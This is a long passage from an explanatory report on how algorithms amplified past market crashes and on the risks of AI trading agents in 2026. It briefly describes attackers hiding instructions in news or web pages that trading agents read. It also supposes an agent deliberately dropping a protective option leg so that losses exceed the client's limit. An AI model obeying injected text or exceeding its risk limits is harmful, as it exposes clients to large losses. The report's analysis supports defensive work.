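The company whose sale was the initial shock had once made a similar sale without causing a crash. The conditions below seem to have turned this one into a fall of 5 to 6 percent, and far more for some shares. The evidence for the first four is strong. The fifth and sixth are plausible but less certain, and the last two apply mainly to individual shares and ETFs.

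1. **Thin depth before the shock.** More than half of the buy orders in the E-mini book had gone by 2:30.
2. **A large order with no price limit.** The sell program would have sold at any price, so a falling price could not slow it down.
3. **A pace set by a signal that the reactions distorted.** The program sold faster as volume rose, and its own sales helped to raise volume.
4. **Small limits on what short-term buyers would hold.** Intermediaries could absorb only a few thousand contracts before they had to pass them on.
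5. **Similar reactions at the same time.** Many firms sold or withdrew within the same few minutes, whether because their programs were alike or because they reached similar limits together.
6. **Links between markets that carried the selling and then became unreliable.** Arbitrage spread the fall from futures to shares, but did not bring in enough buyers when the futures market ran out of them.
7. **Orders waiting to sell after a fall.** Stop-losses became market orders when bids were fewest, and some of them traded at stub quotes.
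8. **No quick, coordinated pause.** The E-mini stopped for five seconds and then recovered. Exchanges had no matching pause for individual shares, and trading firms shut down their own systems one by one, which removed buyers but left the sell orders in place.

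## Other market breaks, and whether algorithms usually worsen them

Most of these conditions occurred together on 6 May 2010, so we cannot tell from that day alone how much damage each one does. Other market breaks involved fewer of them, so their causes are easier to separate. It is harder to say whether such breaks are typical of what algorithms do, because people remember and investigate crashes more than ordinary days.

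### One selling rule at many funds: October 1987

The Dow fell 769 points, or 31 percent, between the close on Tuesday 13 October 1987 and the close on Monday 19 October. It lost 22.6 percent on the Monday alone. It regained only about 100 points the next day, so this was not a flash crash.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) traced the start of the fall to news of a larger-than-expected US trade deficit and a proposed tax law that threatened the takeover boom. It blamed much of what followed on *portfolio insurance*, a strategy that pension funds and other large investors used to limit their losses. A computer model calculated how much of a portfolio to hold in shares at each market level, and the manager reduced exposure as the market fell, mostly by selling stock index futures. The aim was to get the protection of a put option without buying one.

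A typical portfolio insurance model required investors to sell more than 20 percent of a portfolio after the market fell 10 percent. Investors had $60 billion to $90 billion in such programs. Even at the lower figure, each further 1 percent fall required about $1.2 billion of sales. The specialists, the dealers responsible for orderly trading on the New York Stock Exchange, started Monday with at most about $3 billion of buying power. If nobody else had been selling, that would have covered the portfolio insurers' sales for a fall of 2.5 percent.

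By Friday's close the market was down about 10 percent. Under their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could estimate how much selling was still to come, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices, much as traders bought ahead of the volatility funds in February 2018. On Monday the insurers sold nearly $2 billion of shares and $4 billion of futures. This was a small fraction of what their formulas required, so managers' delays and hesitation may have reduced the selling that day. Software that followed the same formulas promptly would have sold more.

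The CFTC, the futures regulator, disagreed about the insurers' role. Its *Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity During October 1987* (1988) concluded that a sudden change in investors' perceptions brought on the fall, and that technical trading strategies did not initiate it. The Task Force also thought that news came first, so the dispute is mainly about how much the insurers amplified the fall. Their share of trading also depends on what is counted. The Task Force put it at over 40 percent of Monday's futures volume, excluding the exchange's own market makers, while *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987* put it at 12 to 24 percent of sales of S&P 500 futures.

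On Tuesday, the futures exchange suspended trading at 12:15 p.m., which cut most portfolio insurers off from the market. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures trading resumed just after 1 p.m., the insurers started selling again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The suspension also kept investors from seeing futures trade far below share prices, which had been frightening them, and from buying futures as a cheap alternative to shares. Still, the timing is hard to reconcile with the view that the insurers' selling made little difference.

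The Task Force described an "illusion of liquidity". Each fund had assumed it could sell quickly when necessary, which was reasonable for a fund selling alone, but they could not all do so at once.

### Similar portfolios: August 2007

Funds can also harm each other without a common selling rule, if they own the same assets. In 2007 many hedge funds used computer models to pick hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to *short*, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Because the funds bought and shorted about equal amounts, a general rise or fall in the market would barely affect these "market-neutral" funds.

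From Monday 6 August to Thursday 9 August 2007, some of the most successful quantitative hedge funds had record losses. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 percent in a week. Yet the S&P 500 rose on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday.

*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008) argues that at least one large fund had to close its positions quickly, probably to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Suppose a fund with $100 million of clients' money owns $400 million of shares and has shorted $400 million of others. A rival with the same positions now closes them. Its sales push the shares the fund owns down 3 percent, and its purchases push the shorted shares up 3 percent. The fund loses $12 million on each side, a total of 24 percent of its capital, although the market as a whole hasn't moved. If it then reduces its own positions, it causes similar losses at other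 funds that hold them.

Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trades, so they built hypothetical portfolios from five well-known stock-picking signals and tracked their returns every five minutes. The pattern of losses suggested a brief unwinding on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one that began when the market opened on 6 August. They also simulated a simple market-making strategy, which made money before and after that week but lost heavily during it. They infer that real market makers cut back from 8 August, so the same sales moved prices further. The funds' strategies rebounded sharply on Friday 10 August, but any fund that had closed its positions on Thursday missed the gains. One would expect such a rebound if forced selling rather than bad news had moved prices.

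The two economists call their explanation speculative and urge scepticism, but it is the most convincing one available because it accounts for both the calm index and the quick rebound. They quote an analyst, Rothman, who concluded that the funds' risk models had not allowed for quantitative funds themselves becoming a source of contagion. Each fund had measured how its shares behaved in the past, when fewer rivals owned them.

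### A software fault and a false headline

Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because of a software error, not a falling market or a crowded strategy. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and customers' orders activated an old function still on that server. The function had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter years earlier and never retested the old code. The server therefore kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' orders.

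The system made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. These positions nearly offset each other, leaving net purchases of about $350 million, too little to raise the market as a whole. But in 37 stocks, the price moved more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

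The losses were a disaster for Knight but hardly a market crash. The faulty program was the initial shock and did not amplify it in the sense used here, because it was not reacting to prices. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders, so it did not stop the program. The SEC (2013) also reported that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and that nobody acted on them.

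On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow fell about 1 percent, and the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost about $136 billion in value. Prices recovered within minutes, after the news agency and the White House denied the story.

The speed of the fall suggests that programs scanning the news did some of the selling, but people read Twitter too, and speed alone can't show how much each group sold. A 1 percent fall was not obviously an overreaction to a report that a president had been injured. Most of it was probably a response to the headline, and only a small part came from traders reacting to the falling price. People have also acted on false news without much help from machines. Wang and Saxena mention a fake press release in 2000 that cost the technology company Emulex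 $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. Faster reading mainly leaves less time for a denial before the selling starts.

### A price spike without a clear trigger: October 2014

None of these causes explains what happened to US government bonds on 15 October 2014. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on the ten-year bond dropped by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded. A bond's price rises when its yield falls, so the price jumped by roughly 1.4 percent and then fell. Over the whole day the yield moved within a range of 0.37 points. The range had been wider on only three days since 1998, and there was major policy news on each of them. On 15 October the only notable news was a slightly disappointing report on retail sales, released an hour before the spike.

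*The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint report by the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the New York Fed, the SEC and the CFTC, found no single cause. There was no equivalent of Waddell & Reed's order, and investors' overall positions changed only modestly during the twelve minutes. As in 2010, market depth was low, and the quantity of waiting orders had fallen dramatically in the hour before.

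High-speed trading firms and bank dealers withdrew in different ways. The trading firms kept quoting a narrow spread but for smaller amounts, and accounted for most of the lost depth. The banks widened their spreads and for a time offered few or no bonds for sale on the main electronic platforms. The trading firms' withdrawal was worse than the banks' for someone buying a thousand bonds, but the reverse was true for someone buying one. A program that measured liquidity by the spread alone could have missed most of the decline.

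The same report gives mixed evidence on high-speed firms as a group. They made the largest share of the aggressive purchases as prices rose and of the aggressive sales as prices fell, but some of them kept supplying orders for others to trade against throughout. Trading never stopped, and the prices of bonds and bond futures stayed closely in line. A market can therefore have a small flash crash, or a similar jump in prices, without a huge order or a breakdown in arbitrage, although the investigation could not establish what triggered this one.

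### Automatic liquidation: October 2025

Crypto exchanges have automated forced trades. Their most popular contract is the *perpetual future*, a bet on a coin's price that never expires. Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, gives the example of a trader who deposits $1,000 and takes a position worth $10,000. A 10 percent fall would use up the deposit, so the exchange's software closes the position after a fall of about 9 percent, with no margin call and no time for the trader to add money. If the price drops 12 percent before the software can sell, the loss is $1,200, and someone else has to cover the $200 that the deposit doesn't.

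On 10 October 2025, the US government unexpectedly announced tariffs of 100 percent on Chinese imports. *Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) reports that within a few hours exchanges had closed more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts, roughly ten times the previous record. The $19 billion is the size of the positions, not the traders' losses. At ten times leverage, for example, the deposits behind those positions would have been $1.9 billion. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) notes that Bitcoin fell 18 percent from its all-time high.

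The tariffs were real news and justified some fall in price. To find out how much the liquidations added, Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used records from Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes every forced trade. These records give both parts of the loop gain for bitcoin contracts on that exchange:

| Time (UTC) | Forced sales per 1% fall | Price fall per $100 million sold | Loop gain |
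|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October, all day | $3.1 million | 1.0% | 0.03 |
| 10 October, 18:00–20:50 | $9.8 million | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| 10 October, 20:50–21:20 | $58.7 million | 0.3% | 0.20 |
| 10 October, 21:20–22:10 | $6.8 million | 2.1% | 0.14 |

A loop gain of 0.2 turns a 10 percent fall into a 12.5 percent fall. On this estimate, the forced sales made the crash somewhat worse but were far from enough to sustain it alone. About 88 percent of them happened in the first half hour, after which there was little left to liquidate.

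The estimate for that half hour depends on a surprisingly small price impact, a third of the previous day's. This is possible because large sales often move prices less per dollar than small ones, but judging by quotes on Hyperliquid, trading usually costs several times more than normal during such crashes. With the previous day's impact, the loop gain would have been 0.59, and a 10 percent fall would have grown to 24 percent. Garcia Seuma separately calculates a loop gain of 0.12, but counts all the forced sales of the first half hour as the initial shock, which leaves out any feedback among them.

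The figures also cover only one exchange, so a low loop gain on Hyperliquid is weak evidence of a low one overall. Bitcoin has nearly the same price everywhere, so a forced sale on Binance, the largest exchange, can trigger liquidations on Hyperliquid, and vice versa. If the other exchanges together had four times as many forced sales as Hyperliquid for each 1 percent fall, and each dollar sold had the same effect on the common price, the loop gain for the whole market would have been close to one. Nobody can check this from public data, because Binance no longer publishes records of individual liquidations.

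Hyperliquid limited the damage to its order book by keeping most forced sales out of it. A backstop fund directly absorbed 63 percent of them, including $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute. Garcia Seuma predicts that exchanges without such a fund would have a higher loop gain.

When losses are too large for liquidations and reserve funds to cover, exchanges use *auto-deleveraging*, in which software closes winning traders' positions. Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes, according to Chitra. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) shows that the closures came in waves, one of which covered $387 million of positions, mainly in four of the largest coins. Chitra estimates that the winners gave up $45 million to $52 million more profit than was needed to cover the shortfall.

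Auto-deleveraging can remove a trader's protection against losses as well as reduce their profit. A trader who owns $10,000 of bitcoin and has bet the same amount on a fall in its price is protected because the two positions cancel. If the exchange closes the winning bet during a crash, the trader bears the full risk of any further fall. Auto-deleveraging protects the exchange, and probably the market, by moving some of the tail risk to accounts that had avoided it.

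### How algorithms behave the rest of the time

These episodes are exceptional, and the evidence from ordinary days favors algorithms. The best-known study is *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011) by Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld. Comparing stocks with more and less algorithmic trading could mislead, because algorithms may prefer stocks that are already liquid. The economists instead used a change at the New York Stock Exchange in 2003, when software began to update published quotes automatically, which made algorithmic trading easier. The exchange introduced the change for different stocks on different dates, so they could compare stocks that already had the new system with stocks that did not yet have it.

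As algorithmic trading increased, spreads narrowed, mainly for large companies' shares. Fewer shares were available at the best price, but the saving from narrower spreads seems to have outweighed that. The economists warned that share prices mostly rose during their sample period, and left open whether algorithms help as much in turbulent or falling markets.

*High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), by Jonathan Brogaard and co-authors, examined whether high-frequency traders worsen sharp price moves, using trades in large Nasdaq stocks from 2008 and 2009. During the most extreme ten-second moves, these firms on average traded against the move, buying as prices fell and selling as they rose. The study found little evidence that they caused such moves. When several stocks made extreme moves at the same time, however, the firms took more liquidity than they supplied.

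Limits on risk probably explain much of the difference. A firm willing to hold $10 million of unwanted shares can buy $2 million of each of five falling stocks, but only $200,000 of each of fifty. The firm can also hedge against a fall in one company's shares by selling similar shares or an index future, but when the whole market is falling, those are falling too, and its hedging adds to the selling.

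More recent evidence from crypto markets also suggests that liquidity gets worse when a whole market falls. Garcia Seuma found that in each of seven crashes between 2022 and 2025, the price impact of each dollar traded on Binance rose to between 1.2 and 3.5 times its normal level. This finding doesn't show whether algorithms or people withdrew liquidity. The crashes were also hard to predict. No measure of price, borrowing or order flow that Garcia Seuma tested gave the textbook warning signal before all seven, and price gave almost none before the two sudden tariff shocks.

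### The crashes that did not happen

A list of crashes is a biased sample for judging algorithms, because it leaves out every fall they kept small. Suppose 1,000 pieces of bad news would each lower share prices by 2 percent in a market without algorithms. With algorithms, 990 of these falls shrink to 1 percent and the other ten grow to 8 percent, so the average fall drops to about 1.1 percent. But the ten large falls are the only ones anybody investigates, and algorithms made every one of them worse. Studies of only ordinary days and studies of only crashes would therefore reach opposite conclusions about algorithms, even if both described their data correctly.

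The record also omits any crashes that algorithms prevented, because nobody opens an inquiry when markets stay calm. Markets crashed before computers, as in October 1929, when the Dow lost 12.8 percent one day and 11.7 percent the next. Some modern shocks might have ended the same way if all market makers had been human.

Good research design reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld selected stocks by the date of a technical change, so their sample doesn't depend on how far prices fell, but it provides little evidence about crashes. Brogaard and his co-authors included extreme moves that never made the news. But their study would have missed any fall that algorithms stopped before it became extreme, so it may understate how much these firms help in single stocks.

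An average can also be the wrong measure for someone exposed to tail risk. In the imaginary market, algorithms halve the usual fall but still leave the client who sold four puts on margin, with the share at $100, worse off. A fall of 1 percent instead of 2 saves this client very little, while a fall of 8 percent, with the jump in implied volatility that often comes with it, is enough to bring a margin call.

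## How AI trading agents decide and place orders in 2026

The programs in these episodes followed rules that people had written in advance, although at Knight nobody remembered them. A client can now give an AI trading agent a goal and let it choose the trades, but many things can go wrong after the agent receives a price and before it places an order.

### One decision from start to finish

Suppose a client tells an agent to earn income from options and lose no more than 10 percent. The share from the earlier examples trades at $100, and the agent is due to sell a put.

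The agent's software first collects the model's inputs, such as recent prices, the available options, the account's positions and the news. All 15 of the academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed use past prices, 14 use news and 12 use company filings. Because the model receives much of this as text, along with the client's instructions, an attacker can hide instructions in a news item or web page. Wang and Saxena cite general tests in which such attacks worked 11 to 30 percent of the time on three leading models from earlier in 2026.

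A language model doesn't by itself remember its previous trades, so the software stores notes and retrieves those that seem relevant. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a research design called FinMem, which files daily news in a shallow layer of memory, quarterly reports in a middle layer and annual reports in a deep one. For a wheel, the most important note records whether the client holds cash or shares and which options the client has already sold, because the right next step depends on both.

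A simple agent may then call the model once to decide what to do. TradingAgents, an open-source design with more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, imitates a trading firm. It calls the model many times, in the roles of analysts, researchers, risk managers and a trader, and passes written arguments between these roles before settling on a trade.

The answer has to be in a form that a computer can process, such as an order to sell one 30-day put with a strike of $95 for $1.20 or more. The software sends the order to the broker, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which The Information describes as a standard that lets authorised agents use outside data and services. The broker checks whether the account can support the trade and sends the order to the market, where it fills like any other order.

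By then the price may have moved. If the share fell to $98 during the four minutes the decision took, the put is now worth about $1.80. The order still fills, probably for more than $1.20, so nothing looks wrong. But the client has sold a put with a strike 3 percent below the share price, while the model's decision was based on a strike 5 percent below it.

Finally, the software records the trade and its result for future decisions. Xia and colleagues treat this feedback as part of what makes an agent adaptive. But it has the same weakness as a client's own track record, because after thirty calm months the agent's notes would contain thirty successful put sales and no crash.

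### What brokers offer

Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, opened its platform to customers' own AI agents on 27 May (Robinhood, 2026). According to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026), the agent trades in a separate account and can use only the money the customer deposits there. The Information reports that the agent can trade without a person approving each trade. Wang and Saxena note that in July the company let every US customer's agent trade options.

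Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, when Robinhood had 27.7 million customers. In its second-quarter results, Robinhood reported nearly 100,000 customers with such accounts, which held over $100 million. For September, Wang and Saxena give more than 150,000 accounts, while the comparison site Finder says Robinhood reported about 200,000 customers and over $1.6 billion of trades. By late October the accounts held more than $250 million, according to a Chinese version of the company's earnings call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

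That is about 0.06 percent of the nearly $400 billion on Robinhood's platform, or roughly $1,250 to $1,700 an account, and less if many customers joined in October. Selling the $95 put fully backed by cash takes $9,500. An average account could run a fully backed wheel only on shares that cost less than about $17. Some accounts must be much larger than the average, but an owner with $1,500 who wants income from options on well-known companies has a strong reason to use positions that need less cash.

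Robinhood has since added an agent inside its own app, so customers no longer need an outside tool such as Claude Code. Finder reports that this agent asks for approval of each trade by default, so it is an assistant until the customer turns approvals off, when it becomes an AI trading agent. Robinhood also lists a feature called Agent Loops as coming soon. It would let agents trade continuously or on a schedule, and a schedule is enough to run the wheel, an options-selling strategy, while markets are calm.

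The broker tastytrade publishes its own MCP connection. According to Wang and Saxena, an agent with permission to trade can use it for options on stocks, indexes and futures, including orders that combine several options. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* names Webull, Public.com and eToro among the companies with related services, and says that the crypto exchange Coinbase announced "Coinbase for Agents" in June.

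### Machine learning inside trading firms

None of these figures covers professional trading firms, many of which used machine learning long before language models could trade. In these firms, a model typically predicts a price change from numerical data, and a conventional algorithm uses that forecast to decide what to order. Other models choose the trades themselves, which makes them AI trading agents even if they can't read text.

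One way to build the second kind is *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by trial and error to collect the largest expected total of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …,

where Rₜ is the reward at time t and γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. Aldridge and colleagues say that trading models typically use a reward based on the return divided by volatility, so that exposure falls when volatility rises. A model trained this way might sell after a sharp fall much as a volatility-target program would, although nobody wrote a rule telling it to.

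Outsiders know little about how common such models are or what limits firms put on them. Wang and Saxena point out that researchers cannot audit hedge funds' private systems. The $250 million in Robinhood's agentic accounts covers only one retail product, and learned models probably trade far more in total.

### How agents differ from the programs of 2010

A retail agent is a very different kind of trader from the ones in the flash crash:

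| | Waddell & Reed's sell program | High-frequency traders in 2010 | Retail AI agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | About a minute | Milliseconds | Seconds to several minutes |
| Size | $4.1 billion in one order | About 4,000 contracts held at most, as a group | Under $2,000 in an average Robinhood account |
| Main inputs | Trading volume | Prices and the order book | Prices, news, company filings and stored notes |
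| How to predict its orders | Apply its one rule | Read its code, which is secret | Test it, though the answers can vary |

Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents in its fastest configuration and found that a typical decision took over four minutes. They put the usual reaction time of high-frequency trading at less than a ten-thousandth of a second. If an agent like TradingAgents had started a typical decision at 2:41:30 p.m. on 6 May 2010, its order would not have been ready until after 2:45:30. By then the E-mini had fallen to its low and CME's five-second pause had begun. A sell order would have gone out just as the recovery started, based on prices four minutes old.

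However, an agent that reasons slowly can still trade quickly. It can spend four minutes deciding to place a stop-loss order, then leave the order with the broker, where it will trigger as soon as the price falls far enough. A future crash could include many fast, forced trades that slow agents had set up days earlier.

If every agentic account at Robinhood had sold everything it held in October 2026, the sales would have come to about 6 percent of Waddell & Reed's 2010 order. That could still be far more than the market for one small company's shares could absorb, but very little for the S&P 500.

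Agents can use much better information than the sell program did, and could detect, for example, that no news explains a fall in prices. But small changes in the input can reverse their decisions. Wang and Saxena gave Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash the false tweet about explosions at the White House that was posted from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013. The model sold in 28 percent of its decisions when the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, and in 96 percent when it said "the President" instead. When the tweet named Obama, most of the answers in which the model did not sell mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax.

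The model had apparently recalled the event instead of judging whether the report was plausible. Nobody could have learned this from the agent's instructions. A developer who tested the agent only on the original tweet would have concluded that it was good at spotting false news.

### Safety limits outside the model

An owner who cannot predict an agent's decisions can still limit what it can do. The client in the example asked the agent to lose no more than 10 percent. If that limit exists only in the instructions, the model has to keep track of it, look up the losses, do the arithmetic correctly and act on the result at every decision. A separate program could do the same check every second, and it would block an order regardless of the model's justification.

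Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for AI trading agents, published between 2023 and early 2026, and found that none describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model. In TradingAgents, a risk team can overrule a trade, but only by exchanging more messages. Two reviewers scored each paper against the same checklist and agreed on 126 of 135 ratings. Twelve of the 15 designs got no credit for at least one of four abilities: noticing a coming crash, reacting to it, containing losses and recovering afterwards.

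A paper may leave out a safeguard that the software has, but none of the seven designs with published code enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is only a field that the model fills in when writing its report. FinMem's cautious mode is switched off in the released code. QuantAgent's release lacks both the risk agent and the stop-loss that its paper describes.

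None of the releases contains code that sends an order to a broker, and a research prototype that can't trade has little need for a kill switch. These gaps become a problem when someone connects the prototype to a real account and assumes that the code includes the safeguards described in the paper. Wang and Saxena say that most retail-built agents come from people with minimal programming experience who let AI coding tools write the software, and these people may not check whether the safeguards are there.

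In the audit, another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, labelled the code after seeing the papers' ratings, which may have influenced its labels. Its three runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. The central finding is more reliable than the individual scores, because a separate text search of the code also found no connection to a broker, and the missing stop-losses are easy to confirm.

Brokers add their own limits, as the law in many places requires. Robinhood, for example, gives the agent a separate account, so it can't reach the customer's other savings whatever the model outputs. The most a customer can lose on shares bought with cash is the deposit, but a sold option can lose more than that unless the account holds enough to cover the worst case. The useful check on an option comes before the sale, because blocking new orders after a 10 percent loss doesn't stop the loss on a put the agent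 sold last week from growing as the share price falls.

### Why an options order is easier to get wrong

An order for shares has a direction and a size. Wang and Saxena list four further choices in an options order: the strike, the expiry date, the implied volatility that the price reflects, and the *legs*, the separate options that make up a combined position. An agent can be right that a share will rise and still lose money because it gets one of these four choices wrong.

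Their most striking example is a *spread*, a position that sells one option and buys another to limit the loss. The agent sells a put with a strike of $100, buys one with a strike of $95 and keeps $1.00 a share. If the share falls below $95, the gain on the bought put offsets any further loss on the sold one. The most the position can lose on 100 shares is

(100 − 95 − 1) × 100 = $400.

If the agent leaves out the bought put, the share could fall all the way to zero, and the loss would be

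(100 − 0 − 1) × 100 = $9,900,

about 25 times as much. (The true figure would be slightly lower, because the client would also save the cost of the bought put.) Both versions are bets that the share won't fall, so a check that compares the order with the agent's opinion of the share would pass either one.

Anyone who sells a $100 put with full cash backing accepts the risk of losing close to $9,900. The danger is that the agent will choose the number of contracts as if the most it could lose were $400 per spread. A client willing to risk $4,000 could sell ten spreads, but without the protective leg, the ten puts could lose about $99,000.

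A broker's margin check would catch this mistake in some accounts. Under the minimum requirements for a put on a single company, selling ten such puts requires about $20,000 of the client's own money when the share price is $100, so the broker would reject the order in an account holding $4,000 but might accept it in one holding $25,000. Sending both legs as a single order, which tastytrade's connection allows, also removes the risk that only the sold put fills. But an agent told to raise income might drop the bought put deliberately, because it expires worthless in most months and the model could easily classify it as a waste of money.

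Volatility can cause a loss even without such a mistake in the legs. Wang and Saxena describe a 30-day call bought just before a company announces its earnings, when implied volatility is 80 percent. If volatility drops to 25 percent after the announcement, the buyer loses money unless the share has risen more than 8.7 percent. An agent running a wheel has the opposite problem, because it may sell a put too cheaply just before the announcement if it relies on an old volatility figure.

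The wheel also depends on accurate records. Suppose an agent owns 100 shares and has sold a call on them at $95, but its notes omit the call, so it sells a second at the same strike for $2 a share. After the second sale, the possible loss has no limit, although each order looks like a normal step in a wheel. If the share rises to $130, the client delivers the 100 shares for the first call and must buy another 100 at $130 for the second, losing $3,300 on it after the premium. An agent that reads its positions from the broker before every order would avoid this, and a broker that forbids uncovered calls would block the second sale.

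A less obvious drawback of regular orders is that other traders can exploit them, for example when an agent sells a similar put every Monday morning. Options trading is spread across many strikes and expiration dates, so few people may be trading any one contract. Wang and Saxena warn that an agent with fixed habits could be the only visible seller, which would let another trader learn its timing and take the other side on better terms.

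Wang and Saxena derived these risks from how options work and did not test an options agent. Their examples show how expensive a mistake can be, but not how often agents make one.

### Results in rising and falling markets

Most tests of AI trading agents have involved shares and crypto, and the best-known ones used models that are now out of date. They are still useful because a few compared results in different market regimes.

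Weixian Waylon Li and co-authors built a test called FINSABER for *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* It covers about two decades and more than 100 stocks, far more than the studies that had reported high returns for LLM trading agents. Most of the agents' advantage disappeared in the longer test. They were too cautious when the market rose and too aggressive when it fell, and the second error is much worse for an option seller.

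Using past prices should have made the test easier for the agents, because a language model's training data may describe what happened next. Gemini, for example, recalled the 2013 hack. An agent that buys shares in a simulated March 2020 may be good at judging crashes, or its training data may have included the market's recovery. The agents did poorly despite this possible advantage, which makes the result more convincing.

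StockBench, a 2025 benchmark, reduced the problem by using prices from after the models' training. Its agents generally did worse than a simple buy-and-hold portfolio in a falling period and better in a rising one. FINSABER also found agents weak in falling markets, but its finding for rising markets was different. LiveTradeBench, also from 2025, tested 21 models in live markets for 50 days and found that high scores for general ability did not mean better trading.

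The most public contest, Alpha Arena, used real money. In October 2025, about a week after the mass liquidations on Hyperliquid, a company called Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade perpetual futures there. When the first season ended in early November, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had gained about 22 percent and a DeepSeek model about 5 percent. The other four had lost between 30 and 63 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost the most. Luck may explain much of the ranking, since each model had one account for about two weeks and could borrow heavily. The size of the losses is more informative, because it shows that four of the six took risks that could have emptied the account within a month or two.

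Newer models may well do better than the ones in these tests. TradingAgents now uses GPT-6 Sol by default, which is much stronger than any of them. But a stronger model still has to wait for evidence. In the earlier example, a trader who saw only prices needed six turbulent days to conclude that the regime had probably changed, and a perfect reasoner would have needed just as many. A model that reads the news could be faster if the news contains a warning, but no announcement explained the fall on 6 May 2010.

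Published returns also deserve some suspicion. Xia and colleagues examined 80 studies that tested agents' trades in a simulated or live market. Only 47 explicitly reported trading costs, and 50 reported keeping the test period separate in time from the data used to build the agent. Trading costs matter especially for a wheel because the gap between an option's bid and ask prices can be a large part of a $1.20 premium.

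The available accounts of agents that run wheels are anecdotes. Owners of trading agents post their returns on X, Reddit and the Chinese network Xiaohongshu but, according to Wang and Saxena, never disclose how the agents work. Someone whose agent has lost $2,380 on a put is also less likely to post. Robinhood's agents have been able to sell options for all US customers only since July 2026, so by early December each could have completed about five monthly puts. With the 4.8 percent monthly crash risk from the earlier example, at which the strategy earns nothing on average, 78 percent of them would still have a perfect record.

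## Whether AI agents trade alike

The average agentic account at Robinhood holds less than $2,000, so one agent's mistake hardly affects the price of a large company's shares. But about 200,000 customers have such accounts, and many of their agents presumably run on the same few language models. The danger to the market depends on how often these agents try to make the same trade at the same time.

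### Why more agents may not cancel out mistakes

Suppose each agent buys or sells somewhat more than it should, by an amount that varies from one decision to the next. Let σ² be the variance of this error, and ρ the average correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average error of N agents then has a variance of

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

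As the number of agents N grows, (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero because unrelated errors cancel, but ρσ², the *variance floor*, stays the same.

A small correlation is enough to matter. Take the thousand accounts from the earlier example, each of which buys or sells 100 shares. The same formula gives the typical size of their combined order:

| Correlation between accounts | Typical net order |
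|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 shares |
| 0.01 | 10,500 shares |
| 0.1 | 31,800 shares |
| 0.5 | 70,700 shares |
| 1 | 100,000 shares |

Nobody comparing two of these accounts would notice a correlation of 0.01, yet it more than triples the order that reaches the market.

### How alike different models are

Jillian Ross, Andrew Lo (who invented Capital Decimation Partners) and three colleagues estimated the floor for language models in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which differed in the gap between the share's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers. They then removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap, since buying an underpriced share helps correct its price, and compared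 the remainder for all 21 pairs of models.

The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging over more models could not reduce the variance below about 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between the models' remainders. Ten models would reduce it to 0.011, compared with 0.002 if they were independent. Even an unlimited number of models would reduce the typical size of the error, which is the square root of the variance, by only about 31 percent.

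Ross and colleagues found that more capable models were more alike, and that coming from the same company made no significant difference. Together, the two factors accounted for 48 or 58 percent of the variation in similarity between pairs of models, depending on which of two general ability scores they used. They conclude that using models from more providers would not address the main cause of the similarity.

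The data don't fully support that conclusion. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs in which both models come from the same company. A test with three such pairs could easily miss a real effect. The 21 pairs also come from only seven models, so one unusual model affects six pairs. This makes the link with capability less certain than a standard significance test suggests.

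The remainder is not purely error either, since models that all buy a little less when analysts turn gloomy are alike but not necessarily wrong. The researchers also averaged five answers, which removed some of the randomness that would make two agents' actual orders differ. The correlation of 0.48 is therefore better as evidence that different models share tendencies than as a forecast of how closely their trades would match.

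### The same model in many accounts

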